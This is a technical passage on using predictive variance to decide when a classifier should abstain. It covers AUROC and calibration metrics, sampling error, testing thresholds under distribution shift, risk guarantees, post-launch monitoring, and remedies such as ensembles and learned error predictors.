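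The AUROC of 0.778 measures the separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, not between correct and incorrect decisions. The two distinctions differ because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Jaeger and colleagues criticise researchers who set out to detect errors but test only the detection of unfamiliar data. The warning about means applies to any two distributions with long tails, so it still applies to errors.

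A class with mean probability $\mu$ has a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$ (see the section on attacks), so a class to which the model gives little probability always has a small variance. The third score in the table compensates for this limit. Toure and Stephens divide each class's variance by $2\mu$, and the sum over classes then approximates mutual information.

They also tested abstention itself, on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, with 30 passes through a Bayesian network. They measured the share of serious cases that the model classed as not serious, counting only the cases it answered. At 80% coverage, this share was 44% with top-class probability, 40% with entropy and 34% with the variance summed over all classes. Total variance did better than top-class probability here, the opposite of the earlier ImageNet result. Using only the variance of the two serious grades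 gave 41%, probably because the model seldom gives those grades much probability. Dividing each grade's variance by $2\mu$ and taking the larger result gave 30%, the lowest share. But this advantage depended on the network. With ordinary dropout, the same score did only about as well as mutual information over the full range of coverages.

### Calibration error measures something else

A model is well calibrated if, among decisions with a stated confidence of 80%, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error groups decisions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across groups. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses two imaginary stock-market models to show that this error reveals little about abstention.

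| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Confidence when right | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The last two rows follow from the first three. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong decisions have the same confidence. Although Model B is badly calibrated, an investor could avoid acting on any of its wrong predictions by ignoring every prediction with a confidence of 0.4.

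Calibration and AUROC don't necessarily improve together in real classifiers either. Galil and colleagues examined 523 ImageNet models and found that the relation depends on the architecture. Larger models in the DLA family had worse calibration and a better AUROC, while the reverse was true in the XCiT family. The connection is even weaker when predictive variance is the score, because variance isn't a probability and the calibration error doesn't use it. The collapsed classifier on CIFAR-100 was an extreme example of this.

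### Sampling error depends on the number of errors

An AUROC from a finite sample is only an estimate. Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived the standard formula for its uncertainty. With $n_w$ wrong and $n_c$ correct decisions and an AUROC of $A$, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{A(1-A)+(n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w\,n_c},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random wrong decisions both have higher variance than one random correct decision. $Q_2$ approximates the probability that one random wrong decision has higher variance than each of two random correct decisions.

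For $A=0.64$, $Q_1$ is 0.471 and $Q_2$ is 0.500. Among 1,000 cases with 200 errors, the standard error is 0.023, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.68. Among 1,000 cases with 10 errors, the standard error is 0.095, and the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.83. The second interval is compatible with a useful signal, no signal or a slight reversal.

Adding correct decisions barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.095 with ten errors and 100,000 cases. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 36 errors, which means labelling around 3,600 cases if the model is 99% accurate. The formula is therefore useful for planning sample sizes. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, used it to check whether its 193 patients were enough and calculated an expected standard error of 0.047.

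*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the individual scores, on 40 sets of results from drug-discovery software. The two methods agreed closely and differed most in the two sets with the fewest positive cases, which had eight and 16. Dependence between cases is a more serious problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* notes that the formula can understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. The same would be true if one student contributed many answers.

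The KS distance also tends to come out too high, because it is the maximum of a noisy curve. If the two distributions were identical, the average KS distance would be about 0.07 with 200 errors among 1,000 cases. With only ten errors it would be about 0.26, which is larger than the true distance of 0.20 when $d=0.5$.

Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues construct intervals for the overlap coefficient by simulating many plausible values for the two means and spreads, computing the overlap for each, and taking the middle 95% of the results. In a simplified version that treats the spreads as known, the interval for $d=0.5$ is about 0.74 to 0.86 with 200 errors and about 0.57 to 1.00 with 10.

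The simplest way to get an interval for the areas under the curves is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the cases, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic. If several cases come from the same person, the engineer should resample people instead of cases. To compare two scores, the engineer should compute an interval for their difference on the same cases. *Operadic consistency* (2026) does this with 2,000 resamples to test whether a new signal improves the ranking of language-model answers. In four of its 16 comparisons, the interval for the improvement included zero.

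### Results by subgroup

A good overall AUROC can hide a group in which errors tend to have lower predictive variance than correct decisions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs belong to a majority group, in which the model makes 140 errors with a mean log-variance of 2. In the remaining 100 inputs, it makes 60 errors with a mean of −0.5. Correct decisions have a mean of 0 in both groups, and all the standard deviations are 1. The AUROC is 0.92 in the majority and 0.36 in the minority, where abstaining on high variance makes results worse, but the overall AUROC is still 0.75.

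The minority's standard error is 0.06, so its interval of 0.25 to 0.47 lies below 0.5, and 100 cases are enough to detect the reversal. If the minority had only five errors, the interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.59. A subgroup's result should therefore include the number of errors, and an interval that includes 0.5 is not evidence that variance separates correct from incorrect decisions in that subgroup.

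Equal AUROCs across subgroups don't guarantee equal treatment either. Sewak and Hothorn note that a characteristic such as age can shift both distributions equally without changing how well a test separates them. Under a common variance threshold, a group whose variances are all lower gets more answers and a higher selective risk, as in the earlier table of shifts when both means fell. A report on each subgroup should therefore include the AUROC and the coverage and selective accuracy at the planned threshold, each with an interval.

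## How can overlap be tested before a threshold is deployed?

A test on randomly held-out data shows how well a variance threshold works on data from the same distribution. To learn how well it will work under other conditions, an engineer has to fix the threshold and then apply it to labelled data from each condition in which the model is likely to be used.

### Choosing the conditions

The engineer starts by listing what could differ after deployment, such as the site, the equipment, the season, the users or the quality of the inputs. The best evidence comes from real data that wasn't used to build the model or choose the threshold. A random split of records from five hospitals puts all five in both the development and test sets, whereas holding out one whole hospital gives an idea of what would happen at a sixth. For molecules, the equivalent is to hold out whole core structures, as Srivastava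 and Kassetty did.

The benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues built for image classifiers is a good model for such a list. It includes 15 types of corruption at five intensities, unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, and entirely new classes. The best score overall was top-class probability from a single pass, so a test of variance should include that score for comparison. (Their dropout scores did not include variance.)

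Artificially corrupted images need no new labels because a blurred image keeps its original one, and raising the severity in steps shows where the threshold stops working. But corrupted copies of the same image are not independent cases. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) applied 15 corruption types at three severities to 1,000 ImageNet images, which gave 45,000 evaluations but only 1,000 different images. It kept all versions of an image in the same split so that an engineer could not choose a threshold on a lightly blurred image and test it on a heavily blurred copy.

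If part of the abstention rule learns from corrupted data, the engineer should also test it on a type of corruption left out of its training. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) did this for a monitor that detects segmentation failures in surgical images. The error-detection AUROC was 0.814 on the omitted corruption types and 0.827 when training included them. The 825 uncorrupted test frames came from only three surgical recordings, so the study resampled whole recordings to estimate the uncertainty in its results.

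If anyone might tamper with the inputs, the list should also include an attacker who knows the abstention rule, for the reasons given in the section on attacks.

### Fixing the threshold and the limits in advance

*ShiftGuard* uses an unusually careful data split, with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images to train the classifier, 2,000 to choose the best training checkpoint, 2,000 to build the scores and a list of candidate thresholds, 1,000 to choose among those thresholds and 10,000 for the final test. A variance rule needs a similar split. The engineer also has to fix the dropout rate, the number of passes and the ensemble size before choosing the threshold.

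The engineer should also write down in advance which results would rule the threshold out, since a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards. Suppose the limits for every condition are an AUROC of at least 0.70, a selective risk of at most 10% and a coverage of at least 60%. The right limits depend on the costs of errors and human review. The illustration below uses the normally distributed log-variances and the threshold of 1 from the earlier examples. "Separation" is the gap between the mean log-variances of wrong and correct decisions.

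| Condition | Full-coverage accuracy | Separation | AUROC | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 1.5 | 0.86 | 73% | 91.6% | None |
| Moderate shift | 65% | 0.8 | 0.71 | 75% | 73.0% | Risk |
| Severe shift | 45% | 0.2 | 0.56 | 81% | 46.6% | AUROC, risk |
| Severe shift, both means up by 1 | 45% | 0.2 | 0.56 | 46% | 49.3% | All three |

In the second and third rows, coverage rises as the model gets worse, because wrong decisions increasingly have variances as low as those of correct ones. Monitoring coverage would therefore not reveal the decline. In the last row, coverage falls sharply, but withholding more than half of the cases raises accuracy by only about four percentage points.

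The moderate shift passes the AUROC limit but still fails badly on risk. Restoring 90% selective accuracy would require lowering the threshold to about −1.14, and the model would then answer only 9% of inputs. Under the severe shift, no threshold reaches 90% selective accuracy at useful coverage.

The last two rows have the same AUROC but very different coverage. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, warn that a model's scores can shift substantially while its AUROC stays stable. They recommend also measuring how much sensitivity and specificity change between datasets at each fixed threshold. For abstention, this means comparing the shares of correct and wrong decisions below the threshold. Between the last two rows, the share falls from 84% to 50% for correct decisions and from 79% to 42% for wrong ones.

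### A test at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, chose the diagnostic thresholds there, and applied them unchanged to X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. They stated their hypotheses in advance, and fitted and evaluated their error detectors on different patients.

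One of the networks, DenseNet-121, still ranked X-rays for edema (fluid in the lungs) well at Stanford, with an AUROC above 0.82. But the share of edema cases it detected at the fixed threshold fell from 42% to 0.8%. A variance threshold for abstaining can fail in the same way as this diagnostic threshold.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a detector could identify the network's false alarms. The distance between the network's output and its diagnostic threshold identified them modestly well at all three sites (AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69). They then added a measure of how concentrated the network's explanation, a heat map of the image, was on the chest. At the original hospital, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors after accounting for the other signals, so the fitted detector gave the measure a negative weight. In Hanoi, concentrated maps went with correct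 decisions, and adding the measure lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023. The engineer needs labels from the new site to discover such a reversal.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed risk

An engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the highest-coverage one that meets the risk limit will tend to pick one that met it by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this with normally distributed scores and a separation of 1.5, as in the clean row above. With 200 labelled cases and a risk limit of 5%, the chosen threshold exceeded the limit on new data in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on the model's error rate.

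The remedy is to compare the limit with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. If $k$ of $m$ accepted calibration cases are wrong, the exact binomial bound $b$, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta' .$$

If the true error rate were $b$, the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer would be $\delta'$. The system uses the highest variance threshold whose bound $b$ is within the limit. To keep the overall chance of a mistake at $\delta$, the simplest method sets $\delta'$ to $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds it considers.

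Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tries only 13 thresholds for 5,000 cases. With top-class probability as the score and a target error rate of 2% on CIFAR-10, the error rate on test images was 1.5% at 85% coverage. All their reported test error rates were within the bounds, but the bounds look too tight. For the 1% target, the published figures correspond to about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted calibration images. At the stated confidence of 99.9%, the formula gives a bound of about 1.3% even for a single threshold, but they report 0.99%.

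With no errors, the formula simplifies to $(1-b)^m=\delta'$. To show at 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%, a single threshold fixed in advance needs 59 accepted cases without an error. *ShiftGuard* compares 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so each must meet a much stricter standard and needs at least 171 accepted cases. With only 250 calibration images, a score based on distances inside the network could not meet the 5% target at any threshold. With 1,000 images, entropy met the target and accepted 84.8% of the test images with an error rate of 2.05%. An error rate this far below the target is normal because the bound is conservative.

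The choice of bound also affects how many cases the test needs. In Zhou and Wang's setting, with 200 cases and a limit of 10%, the exact bound requires 73 accepted cases without an error. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and more general bound, requires 380, so even a perfect detector could not pass with only 200 cases.

If variance doesn't help distinguish correct from incorrect decisions and the model's error rate is above the limit, a threshold will rarely pass, so the system will usually abstain on everything. In Zhou and Wang's simulation, where the model was wrong 30% of the time and the limit was 10%, no threshold passed the test based on the exact bound, even with a separation of 1.5.

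### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure. The engineer takes about 500 labelled cases, scores each one by how little probability the model gave the true class, and finds roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. For a new case, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than that value. It then includes the true class with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the model is. (Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", which has a different meaning here.)

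This guarantee doesn't limit selective risk, as the tests of decision models showed. Suppose the system answers only when the set contains exactly one class, which happens for 40% of inputs. The guarantee permits failures on 10% of all inputs, and these could all be among the answered ones, giving a selective risk of 25%. Calibrating only on the answered cases also requires care because, as *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out, selection can make the calibration data differ from the new data unless the selection rule treats both the same way.

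### Why the guarantees fail under shift

Both kinds of guarantee require the calibration data to be exchangeable with the new data, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but calibration data from one hospital and new data from another generally don't.

Zhou and Wang measured the effect by splitting the same data in two ways. They created six groups with different error rates and score distributions, and allowed each guaranteed threshold a 10% chance of exceeding its limit. When all six groups appeared in both calibration and test data, the thresholds based on the tighter bounds exceeded their limits in at most 1% of trials. When three groups supplied the calibration data and the other three the test data, those thresholds exceeded their limits in 9% to 30% of trials. In a real task, detecting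 machine faults by sound, nearly all the failures came from one type of machine. The threshold exceeded its limit in 63% of the runs that tested it on valves and in none of the others.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found the same problem when language models moved between datasets, where fixed thresholds missed their risk target in 14 of 16 transfers. For robots, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies its threshold unchanged to shifted tasks, but sensibly limits the guarantee to successful runs on familiar tasks and relies on measurement for the rest.

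Kotte also gives a quick check that doesn't depend on the score. If a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of inputs and the risk limit is $\alpha$, it must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them, even with a perfect ranking. With a limit of 10%, this is 28% under the moderate shift in the table and 50% under the severe one. The threshold of 1 withheld only 25% and 19%, so it could not have met the limit however well variance had separated the errors.

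### What unlabelled data can show

Unlabelled inputs from a new site are usually plentiful, but estimating the model's accuracy from them is difficult because the same inputs can be consistent with very different accuracies.

Suppose a classifier's only input is the result of a medical test that is positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, and it predicts sickness whenever the test is positive. In the original data, half of the people are sick, 60% test positive and the classifier is wrong 20% of the time. At a new hospital, only 42% test positive. If people with a given test result are as likely to be sick as before, the error rate is about 18%. If instead the test is positive for the same percentages of sick and healthy people as before, and only the share of sick people has changed, then 20% of people are sick and the error rate is 26%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled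 data, so we can't tell from that data whether the classifier has become better or worse.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if assumptions about the shift leave one possible relation between inputs and labels. If two relations fit the data, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. So no method can work for every kind of shift. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result, which holds even with unlimited unlabelled data, for conformal thresholds set separately for each class.

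**Importance weighting** weights each old labelled case by the ratio of such inputs' share of the new data to their share of the old. It assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, and that the old data include every kind of input in the new data. Suppose portable scanners produced 20% of the old images and produce 60% of the new ones. Portable images then get a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 0.5. If the selective risk is 20% on portable images and 5% on the rest, and coverage is the same for both, the estimated selective risk rises from 8% to 14%. But in the earlier example where a fifth of the true classes flipped, the inputs hadn't changed, so every weight would be 1. The estimate of selective accuracy would stay at 95.5% when the true value was 77.3%.

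The opposite assumption is that each class still looks the same but the class proportions have changed. Shrikumar and colleagues use unlabelled data to adjust a model's probabilities for the new proportions, and warn that abstention thresholds tuned on the old proportions may no longer be best. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of a change, but a new population and faulty data can occur together.

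Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a model's error rate on new data. It finds the confidence level below which the share of old cases equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below that level is the estimate, assuming the same level works on the new data. In their experiments on corrupted images, new image collections and other shifts, the method estimated accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods.

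They used top-class probability and entropy. If we apply the same idea to variance in the earlier table, the log-variance level is 1.27, because 20% of clean inputs are above it.

| Condition | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 80% |
| Moderate shift | 65% | 82% |
| Severe shift | 45% | 88% |
| Severe shift, both means up by 1 | 45% | 56% |

The estimate rises as the model gets worse, because it counts only high-variance inputs and most of the new errors have low variance. This method can't be used to check for overlap because its assumption fails when the overlap grows.

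**Model disagreement** can detect some shifts from very few inputs. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) trains additional classifiers to agree with the original model on its training data and disagree with it on the new inputs. If they can disagree much more on the new inputs than on fresh inputs from the original source, the training data evidently leave the right answers for the new inputs less certain. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of CIFAR-10, the test detected the shift 83% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

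Ordinary ensemble members aren't trained to disagree in this way, so this test can find a problem that predictive variance misses. It assumes that only the inputs have changed, and its results depend on how flexible the classifiers are. Classifiers that are too simple can't disagree, while those that are too flexible or trained for too long disagree about everything.

**Shift detectors** test whether new inputs differ from old ones. They need no assumption about labels, but for the same reason they can't show whether a difference is harmful. Ginsberg gives the example of blacking out the corners of handwritten digit images, a change that any detector could pick up but that hardly affects the classifier. Detectors are most useful for revealing a condition that the engineer hadn't listed and that needs its own labelled test.

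### How many labels does an audit need?

Finding a serious failure takes few labels. If the limit on selective risk is 10%, the engineer can label 40 randomly chosen answered cases and reject the rule if eight or more are wrong. This test would reject a rule with a true risk of exactly 10% only 4% of the time, but it would reject the rule in the moderate-shift row, which has a risk of 27%, nearly 90% of the time.

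Showing that a rule is good enough takes more cases. With 200 answered cases, the upper 95% bound on risk is below 10% if there are 12 errors or fewer, and a rule with a true risk of 5% has about an 80% chance of passing. The clean rule in the table has a risk of 8.4%, which is so close to the limit that it would need about 2,000 answered cases to have an 80% chance of passing. Whoever writes the limits should therefore specify whether they apply to the estimated risk or to its upper bound.

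These numbers cover only selective risk, for one condition, one threshold and independent cases. Measuring the AUROC also requires labels for withheld cases. Separate guarantees for each class require more labels. Under the procedure of Han and colleagues, with ten classes, the audit needs at least 57 labels per class to set any useful conformal threshold at a 90% target with 95% confidence. If a class makes up 1% of the inputs, collecting 57 examples at random means labelling about 5,700 cases. Halving the error in the thresholds takes roughly four times as many labels.

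Labels from a new site can also improve the rule. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses them to train a second model that predicts when the first will fail. But the engineer then needs separate labels to test the result.

### Checking the threshold after launch

After launch, the people who handle withheld cases label them as they work, but nobody routinely checks the answers the system gives. The operator therefore has to label a random sample of answered cases to detect confident errors.

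Repeating an ordinary test every week causes too many false alarms. At the 5% level, 52 independent weekly tests have a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year even if nothing has changed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a solution by Podkopaev and Ramdas, who use confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check as often as they like. The monitor raises an alarm when

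$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon,$$

where $U_0$ is an upper bound on the risk before launch, $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average risk since launch, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate.

To monitor abstention, the operator applies this to selective risk. Suppose that 1,000 answered cases before launch had an error rate of 8.4%. If the bound is allowed a 2.5% chance of failing, Hoeffding's inequality adds 4.3 points, so the upper bound $U_0$ is 12.7%. If the operator tolerates an increase of five points, the alarm sounds only once the lower bound passes 17.7%. More labels before launch would therefore make the monitor more sensitive.

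In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of labels needed by using a second model to predict the missing ones. They then use a small labelled sample to correct the resulting error estimate. Suppose the predicted labels give an error rate of 6% on 10,000 unlabelled cases, and 5% on 200 labelled cases where the true rate is 13%. The corrected estimate is 6 + (13 − 5) = 14%. Poorly predicted labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Zhang and colleagues point out that monitoring without any labels requires assumptions about the model's calibration, which are difficult to check.

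Selective risk averaged since launch also reacts slowly to a late change. If the weekly risk is 8% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 28%, the average takes another 17 weeks to pass 13%, even with perfect measurement. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead bounds the risk within a recent window, using a small random sample of labels. A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer labels, so its bounds are wider. With any window, an alarm comes only after some of the harm has happened. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) acknowledges that its monitor can offer little assurance about the future without further assumptions about how the data may change.

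## What can be done when the overlap is large?

Moving the threshold can't fix a large overlap, because every threshold corresponds to a point on the same risk-coverage curve. Rescaling the variance, for example into an estimated probability of error, doesn't help either if it ranks the inputs in the same order.

Rescaling the variance in a way that changes the order of decisions can help if the variance distributions of correct and wrong decisions have different shapes. In the earlier example with errors at both extremes, answering only when the variance was moderate gave 94.6% accuracy. But if the two distributions are the same, no function of the variance can separate correct decisions from wrong ones. The remaining options are to use a different score, use a better model, or divide the work differently between the model and people.

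### The gap to a perfect ranking

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a score falls short of a perfect ranking, which puts every correct decision ahead of every wrong one. If full-coverage accuracy is $p$, a perfect ranking has a selective accuracy of 1 at any coverage $c\le p$, and $p/c$ at higher coverage. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the score's actual selective accuracy. In the running example with complete overlap, selective accuracy is 80% at 84.1% coverage. A perfect ranking would give 95.1%, so the gap is 15.1 points. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess area used in earlier sections.

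Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms.

| Term | Source of the gap | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the best possible rule would make | Repeated or cleaner labels |
| Approximation | Errors that the best possible rule would avoid | A larger model, or one trained to imitate a larger model |
| Ranking | Answering the wrong inputs at a given coverage | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's internal features |
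| Statistical | Sampling error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ test cases | More validation data |
| Miscellaneous | Imperfect training and distribution shift | Better optimisation, adaptation to the new data |

The ranking term is the one that a new score can change. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that the model's decision on $x$ is correct, $A_c$ the set of inputs the system answers at coverage $c$, and $A_c^{*}$ the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta$. Then

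$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=\mathbb E[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c^{*}]-\mathbb E[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c].$$

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half of the inputs and 65% of the time on the other half. At 50% coverage, a random ranking gives 80% selective accuracy, 20 points below the ideal. Ranking by $\eta$ would recover 15 of those points. The other five would remain under any score, because the model is sometimes wrong even on its better half. If the model were right 80% of the time on every input, the ranking term would be zero and no score computed from the input could do better than a random ranking.

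A large overlap can mean either that variance is a poor score or that no good score exists for this model, and each case needs a different remedy.

(The published formula for the approximation term doesn't match its description. With two classes it is zero wherever the model predicts class 1, even if that prediction is wrong. The bound holds if the term instead measures how much more often the model errs than the best possible rule. It is then a loose bound, so the five terms don't add up to the gap.)

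### Why calibration rarely helps

Many calibration methods apply an increasing function to the confidence score, which leaves the order and therefore the gap unchanged. Histogram binning can make the ranking worse, because it gives all scores in a range the same value and so discards their order.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because with three or more classes, dividing the raw outputs by a constant $T$ can swap the order of two inputs ranked by confidence. For example, suppose the raw outputs are (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another, as in Rabanser and Papernot. The top-class probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at $T=1$, and 0.411 and 0.428 at $T=3$. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is unconvincing because two inputs can stay swapped at every temperature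 beyond the crossing point, but their experiments are better evidence that swaps are rare.

The table compares four methods on CIFAR-100 with three networks. It gives the average gap, with the calibration error in brackets, as printed in Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
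| With temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but hardly changed its gap. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, reduced the gap slightly, and the ensemble reduced it most. Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from higher accuracy, because the excess area also depends on accuracy.

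*A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli et al., 2024) reports a much larger effect of temperature scaling on ImageNet. The paper scores each input by $1-\sum_c p_c^2$ and sets the threshold to keep 95% of the correct decisions. Temperature scaling cut the share of errors that were also kept from 76.0% to 55.4%. The network was very badly calibrated before scaling (a calibration error of 0.41), and with a thousand classes, temperature scaling can greatly change how inputs rank by score. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the networks were already well calibrated, the share changed by no more than three percentage points. Temperature scaling takes little effort, so it is worth trying, especially on a badly calibrated model with many classes.

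Temperature scaling can also reorder predictive variances, even with two classes, if the engineer applies it to each pass before computing the variance. Suppose that over two passes, the raw outputs for the two classes differ by 0 and 1 on the first input, and by 3 and 6 on the second. The variances of the predicted probability are 0.0133 for the first input and 0.0005 for the second. With $T=3$ they become 0.0017 and 0.0056, so the second input now has the higher variance. Neither study tested whether this makes variance a better score.

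Distribution shift widens the gap further. On CIFAR-10C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images, the average gap was 0.004 without corruption and 0.106 at the highest of five severities. The gap also grew on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset, when the test images came from a different hospital system. Part of the increase comes from lower accuracy, as with the corrupted satellite images, so these figures don't measure the loss of ranking alone.

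### More diverse ensembles

A more diverse ensemble helps when the versions of a model make the same errors only because they are so similar. The simplest change is to replace dropout passes with separately trained networks, which widened the intervals in the data gap that dropout had missed. Using different architectures or pretraining the networks separately adds more diversity.

Saving a network at several points during one training run provides several versions with less compute than training separate networks. In *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025) build an abstention score from such checkpoints and report better results than earlier methods on image classification, regression and time series. However, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* illustrates that late checkpoints from one run stay close to a single solution, whereas separate runs can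 reach different ones. Checkpoints therefore seem less likely than separate runs to expose an error inherent in that solution.

Diversity can also lower accuracy too much. The thesis describes an experiment on models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit any single record's influence on the model. Compared with training every ensemble member on all of the data, giving each member a separate part lowered full-coverage accuracy and made abstention less effective.

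Under distribution shift, the benefit of an ensemble depends on whether its members extrapolate differently, as separately trained networks did in the engineering benchmark. An ensemble cannot reveal errors caused by misleading training data that all its members share, or by a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### A learned predictor of errors

If a model repeatedly makes the same confident mistakes, a second model may learn to recognise them from labelled examples of right and wrong decisions. This approach can address errors that predictions share because it doesn't rely on disagreement between them.

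Rabanser and Papernot used such a predictor as a diagnostic. They held back a fifth of the training images, took the 512 internal features that a ResNet-18 computes just before its output, and trained a small network on them to predict whether each decision was wrong. They checked whether this network had a lower squared error than the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, it showed almost no improvement during training. On CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, a dataset of 196 car models, it improved much more over plain top-class probability, with or without temperature scaling. It was little better than an ensemble on either dataset, and it was better than self-adaptive training only on StanfordCars.

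A lower squared error can come from better calibration alone, so an engineer who copies this test should compare error-detection AUROCs instead. If a well-fitted predictor with plenty of labelled errors can't rank errors better than chance, those features probably can't provide a usable score.

Dadalto and colleagues learn something simpler, a weight $d_{ij}$ for each pair of classes. Their score is

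$$\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j ,$$

where $d_{ii}=0$ and $d_{ij}$ is large if the model tends to divide its probability between classes $i$ and $j$ when it is wrong. If every other weight is 1, this is the same as $1-\sum_c p_c^2$. Suppose one image gets probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and another 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck. Equal weights give both a score of 0.42. If the model often confuses cats with dogs but seldom with trucks, and the learned weights are 1 and 0.1, the scores are 0.42 and 0.042.

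Learning the weights took only hundreds or a few thousand labelled decisions. After tuning, the learned weights let through the smallest share of errors in 11 of 20 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the threshold set to keep 95% of correct decisions. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the share was 18.3% with learned weights, 21.5% with equal weights and 32.7% with plain top-class probability.

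Most of that improvement seems to come from tuning. With default settings, learned weights let through 32.7% of that network's errors, compared with 31.1% for equal weights, and they were also slightly worse on the other three CIFAR tests. Learned weights were much better on the miscalibrated ImageNet network (51.7% against 76.0%), but using temperature scaling with equal weights closed most of that gap.

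When the data shift, a learned predictor can recognise the kinds of error it was trained on, but it has no examples of new kinds. Dadalto and colleagues tuned their score on clean images only, and the score still did at least as well as equal weights on heavily corrupted images. In the chest X-ray study, however, one signal of error changed direction between hospitals. An engineer who has labels from the new condition should include them in training and test on others.

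### Distance in feature space

Overlap can also occur because all versions of the model happen to agree on unfamiliar inputs. Using the network's internal features to measure how far an input lies from familiar examples addresses this cause. *ShiftGuard* tested combining this distance with confidence on CIFAR-10 and found that it made the ranking worse.

The distance in this study is between an image's features and the average features of correctly classified images in the predicted class. A logistic regression fitted on 1,000 labelled images combined the signals. The last two columns show how many of the 10,000 test images each score accepted under a statistical guarantee that the error rate was at most 5%.

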